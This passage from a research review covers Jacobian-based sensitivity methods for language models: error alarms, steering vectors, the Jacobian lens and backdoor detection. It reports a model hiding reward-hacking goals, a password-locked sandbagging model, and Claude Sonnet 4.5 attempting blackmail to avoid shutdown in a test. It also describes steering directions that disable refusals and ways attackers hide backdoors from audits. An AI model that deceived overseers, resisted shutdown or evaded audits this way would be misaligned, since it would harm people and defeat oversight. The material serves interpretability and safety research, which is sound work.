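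A classifier trained on the separate values for each head did better on familiar material, with an average AUROC of 0.867. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.868, so the attention Jacobian had no advantage there. On a dataset it had not seen in training, the HeadEntropy classifier did no better than the plain average. Its AUROC on medical questions fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when Qwen3-8B sampled its answers at random instead of choosing the most likely tokens, though the model's own accuracy also fell below chance.

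### How far a hidden state can move

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a safety margin for the next token, the Token Constraint Bound. They take the Jacobian J from the final hidden state to the next-token probabilities and define

δ = ε/‖J‖_F,

where ε is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities. Its exact norm is

‖J‖_F² = Σ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its row in the unembedding matrix, and μ is the probability-weighted average of these rows. A larger δ is supposed to mean a more stable prediction.

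The bound does not measure how far the state can move before the top token changes. If N tokens are equally likely and all lie at distance D from μ, δ is ε√N/D. A hundred-way tie therefore looks seven times as stable as a two-way tie, although an arbitrarily small movement of the state can change the top token in both. In experiments on 309 varied prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens, so the model appeared more stable when it was less certain. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, that correlation was only 0.08, while the correlation between δ and the gap between the top two scores was 0.62.

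The shortest distance the final hidden state must move to change the predicted token is easy to compute exactly, apart from rounding. The scores are a linear function of that state, so the distance to a tie between the top token and a rival is the gap between their scores divided by the distance between their rows in the unembedding matrix. The smallest of these values over all rivals is the distance to a change of token.

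Even an exact distance would not reveal a confident mistake. Liu and colleagues took a school mathematics problem that the model solved every time and added an irrelevant remark that the worker "works 7 days a week". Accuracy fell to 0%, while δ rose from 8.2 to 47. Another version of the prompt also produced no correct answers, with a δ of about 49,450. They say the bound uncovers this type of failure, but a user who did not know the right answer would see only a reassuring number. The gap between the top two scores, an ordinary measure of confidence, was equally misleading, rising from 3.25 to 11.29.

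The bound may be more useful for choosing prompts. Liu and colleagues selected prompts either by the probability the model assigned to the right answer or by accuracy together with δ. The first method gave an average accuracy of 70% and the second 72%, but on the worst rewordings of the questions, accuracy was 40% with the first and 65% with the second. This suggests that δ helps to find prompts that tolerate rewording, but the second method also selected for accuracy directly, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the bound alone.

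Neither study settles whether sensitivity improves error prediction over confidence alone. HeadEntropy beats token entropy on four models out of five, but Ostmeier and colleagues did not combine the two. The Token Constraint Bound contains extra information because it depends on the unembedding matrix as well as the probabilities, but the experiments do not show that this information predicts wrong answers. A direct test would fit one predictor to confidence alone and another to both confidence and sensitivity, then compare them on new questions and new models.

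### When failures are rare

If failures are rare, even a very good test raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and the test flags 95% of bad inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

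No method in the table performs nearly as well as the alarm in this example. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of wrong answers with a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.99. Under the same assumption, HeadEntropy, which has an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen3-8B, would catch about 36% of wrong answers at that false-alarm rate.

A sensitivity alarm can still be useful when errors are common. Qwen3-8B gets 42% of its trivia questions wrong, and at that rate about 84% of the alarms would flag real errors. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were wrong, less than 1% of the alarms would. A sensitivity score could therefore help decide which trivia answers to check, but it would be nearly useless by itself for finding a rare attack.

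An operator can use a weak alarm to choose inputs for a second check that takes more resources. In the first example, 0.1% of all inputs are bad, compared with about 2% of those the alarm flags. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share to about 27% among inputs flagged by both, but only if its mistakes were independent of the alarm's. Two sensitivity measures probably would not make independent mistakes, because an ordinary image near a class boundary could set off both.

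## Sensitive directions and hidden behaviour

An alarm reduces the Jacobian to a single number and discards its directions. The directions may be more useful to an auditor, someone who examines a model for unwanted behaviour. The auditor can push the model along a sensitive direction and see what it does, or use derivatives to translate an internal activation into words. Both methods can reveal what a model can do, but the auditor needs further evidence to show that the model does it in normal use.

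### Searching for unknown behaviours

Researchers can *steer* a language model by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream while it runs. A common method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), computes this vector by running the model on pairs of opposed prompts and averaging the differences between their activations. To use CAA, researchers must know in advance which behaviour to look for.

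Andrew Mack and Alex Turner wanted to find behaviours that nobody had thought to ask about. Their method MELBO searches for a vector of fixed length that changes a later layer as much as possible when added at an early one. In 2024 they extended it to *deep causal transcoding*, which looks for many such vectors together. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the later layer, averaged over token positions, that results from adding θ at the early layer. The method approximates it as

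Δ(θ) ≈ α₁g(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂g(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

Each v is a direction at the early layer, u is the direction of its effect at the later layer, α is the strength of the effect, and g is a simple function such as the exponential. The researcher then adds each v in turn to the early layer's activations and reads the model's output.

The method assumes that simple connections between distant layers control many behaviours. For example, an early layer might represent a request as harmful, and a later layer might use that representation to trigger a refusal. Random changes tend to fade over many layers, so a direction that still has a large effect in much later layers is more likely to matter to the model's behaviour.

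If g(z) = z, the best directions are the singular directions of the Jacobian between the two layers. These are always perpendicular, but the directions of a model's concepts may not be. Suppose two concept directions are 60 degrees apart, and each produces its own effect with a gain of 1, with the two effects perpendicular to each other. Neither singular direction then isolates a concept. The top one lies halfway between the concepts, has a gain of 1.22 and produces both effects. The other has a gain of 0.71 and increases one effect while reducing the other.

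Mack and Turner found that this linear version gave the least promising results and the exponential version the best. They also found several independent directions that made a Qwen chat model comply with harmful requests. Another direction partly restored the ability of a mathematics model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password.

### Power Steering

The linear version needs little compute. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, call it Power Steering because it uses block power iteration. It finds the top singular directions between two layers in roughly the time of 15 forward passes. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and therefore 780 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, so mapping all of them for one prompt would take about as long as 11,700 passes.

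Ayyub and Strand tested the method on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risks from advanced AI, which cover subjects such as resistance to being shut down. They measured how much steering shifted the scores of the possible answers, and had another language model judge the steered model's text. Power Steering and MELBO steered the model more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on answer scores, and MELBO did slightly better on written text.

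The map of layer pairs for a single phishing-email request also gave directions that stopped the model from refusing. These worked on some other categories of harmful request, but not all. Ayyub and Strand found steering easiest on prompts where the model could plausibly give either of two responses, such as refusing or complying, probably because the gap between them is small.

The size of a singular value poorly predicts whether its direction will produce an interesting behaviour. In one experiment, the prompt gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base examples of answers without working, followed by a problem such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?". The model copied the style of the examples and got about 6% of such problems right. Adding one of the singular directions between layers 7 and 25 made it work through the steps, and accuracy rose to 90%. The top singular direction between the same layers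 did not help.

The same experiment shows that a model may make little use of a direction it is very sensitive to. Compared with its size along a random direction, the early layer's normal output on the arithmetic problems was 3.7 times as large along the helpful direction and only a third as large along the top singular direction.

A search can also miss behaviours if it tests only the arbitrary sign that the software returns for each singular direction. The directions v and −v have the same gain, but one may make a model refuse and the other may make it comply.

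### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens reads an activation instead of changing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, defines one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. To read an activation h, the lens computes

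softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation, on average over many contexts, disposes the model to say now or later.

An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the unembedding matrix directly. This works reasonably well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same concept along different directions, and J_ℓ corrects for that.

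The lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation, which is much larger than the changes for which a derivative is accurate, so the first-order formula doesn't guarantee the right words. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) defend the lens as an approximate best linear fit from activations to outputs. Ostrow and colleagues object that this argument assumes activations follow a bell curve, whereas real ones include a few enormous values. For now, the main support for the lens is experimental.

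One experiment used a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model had learned that the reward models that scored its answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and it exploited those biases while concealing that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the start of the model's responses. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the objective, and neither appeared when the researchers applied the logit lens to the model with the objective.

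This is good evidence that the lens can detect a hidden disposition on ordinary prompts. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for. The rest of the list was mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the two unusual words and work out what they meant.

A second experiment tested whether a model uses the directions that the lens finds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and related words from the model's middle layers. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Recognizing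 the test had therefore helped keep the model from attempting blackmail.

Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. A well-practised behaviour might run automatically without involving the representations the lens reads, and the lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token. For example, "blackmail" appears only as "black".

Attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. An invited commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that their lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, but the replication reports that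 it also did worse on the task where, in theory, it should do better. The lens may work poorly in small, old models.

The paper also compares the representations the lens finds to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. The safety applications do not depend on this comparison. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant whether or not the analogy holds.

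### Which directions survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions the lens favours. They use a slightly different average, over later positions only, and split the averaged Jacobian's gain along a direction v of length 1 into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

- a(v) is the average size of the response to a nudge along v. It is large if the nudge grows through the layers, so it plays the role of a finite-time Lyapunov exponent.
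- ρ_τ(v) is 1 if the response is the same at every later token, and falls towards 0 if it keeps changing direction from token to token.
- ρ_c(v) is 1 if the response is the same in every context, and falls towards 0 if different contexts produce conflicting responses.

The formula holds by definition because the denominators of its factors cancel, so no experiment could contradict it. But it explains why the lens is good at finding lasting themes, such as a hidden objective, and poor at finding effects that change from word to word.

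Ostrow and colleagues tested whether real models have directions that score well on all three factors. They used encyclopedia articles to fit lenses in four models, then measured the factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The top-ranked lens directions had larger and more consistent responses than random ones, and all three factors declined steadily down the ranking. The directions along which activations vary most also had surprisingly large responses. In Qwen3-14B, after the fifth direction, these responses were as large as those of the lens directions, but not as consistent.

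*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the averaged lens vector for a token is still the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts. But each context may have a much steeper direction of its own. Suppose the gradient of the score is (1, 5) on one prompt and (1, −5) on another. The average is (1, 0), and a unit step in that direction raises the score by 1 on both prompts. A unit step along either prompt's own gradient raises the score on that prompt by about 5.1.

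Averaging can hide sensitivity when large effects of opposite sign cancel, or when large effects are rare. The table compares three directions by average response, root-mean-square gain and largest gain on any prompt.

| Response to a nudge of size 1 | Average response | Root-mean-square gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 on one prompt in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 100 |
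| +10 on half the prompts, −10 on the rest | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The harmless first direction ranks highest by the average and lowest by the other two measures. An auditor looking for instability could average JᵀJ over prompts instead of J to find the directions with the highest root-mean-square gain, since squared gains cannot cancel. Power iteration still works, because it only requires computing Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv) for each prompt.

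Steps that make the lens easier to read can make it less useful for finding instability. Gurnee and colleagues note that Jacobians from single prompts sometimes include extreme values, and they tried using medians or leaving out prompts with unusually large Jacobians. This is reasonable for building a general mapping from activations to words, but anyone looking for instability should examine those prompts first.

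No method of combining the Jacobians can compensate for a sample that lacks the critical prompt. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a sample of a thousand prompts has a 0.1% chance of containing it.

### A test on hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested whether Jacobian lenses help to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to respond to triggers by giving a fixed reply, working a topic into its answers, complying with harmful requests or taking a negative view of one person.

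Their most successful method starts from the difference in weights between the suspect model and the original. It takes the top singular directions of this difference at each layer and uses a lens from the original model to turn them into words. The lens is a refined version called the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately in each, and then combines the averages, giving small or negative weight to clusters that produce incoherent words.

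The method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. It did better than the same weight comparison done with the logit lens in all 12, and better than the comparison done with the original Jacobian lens in 11.

These results support using the lens to read directions, but they don't support the idea that backdoors lie along sensitive directions. The directions came from the change in the weights, and the Jacobian was used only to interpret them. The method also requires the original model, and the tester must already know the target word to compute the score.

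An attacker can also hide the backdoor from the weight comparison by reordering the network's hidden units or by training only the layers that read from the residual stream. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text still worked after those changes. But they failed when the attacker trained the model to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

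### From a direction to a behaviour

Adding a vector along a direction shows whether the direction can cause a behaviour, but not whether the model normally uses it. Removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour changes, as in the blackmail experiment, gives better evidence of normal use. An auditor should compare both interventions with changes of the same size along random directions, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

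A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering the model. Shafran and Geva found that probes often detect a concept along directions that have little effect on the output. When they restricted the probes to the most sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The effect of a direction also depended on the context, and in some contexts steering along a concept's direction made the model less likely to express that concept.

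In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens on six models just before they began to answer. They counted how many of the lens's top 100 words related to safety, both for 313 harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that sounded alarming. The counts distinguished models with strong internal safety mechanisms from those with weak ones, but the researchers caution that a model can recognize a dangerous request and still give a harmful answer.

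A hidden behaviour may also have no sensitive direction at all until its trigger appears. Suppose a model's later layers add

50 × ReLU(v·x − 10) u

to the output, where u and v have length 1 and v·x stays below 3 on ordinary text. The gain along v is then exactly 0 on every ordinary prompt, so the average, the root-mean-square gain and the largest gain are all 0 too. A trigger that raises v·x to 12 changes the output by 100, and the gain there is 50.

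Power Steering could not find v from ordinary prompts. A search with larger vectors could find it only if one of them pushed v·x past the threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would typically need a length of about 450 to raise v·x from 3 to 10, and a vector that long might disrupt the model in many other ways.

Backdoors are not always this well hidden. The model with the hidden objective showed signs of it on ordinary prompts, and most of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained left readable traces in the weights. But their paper cites earlier work showing that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so failing to find a backdoor does not prove that a model has none.
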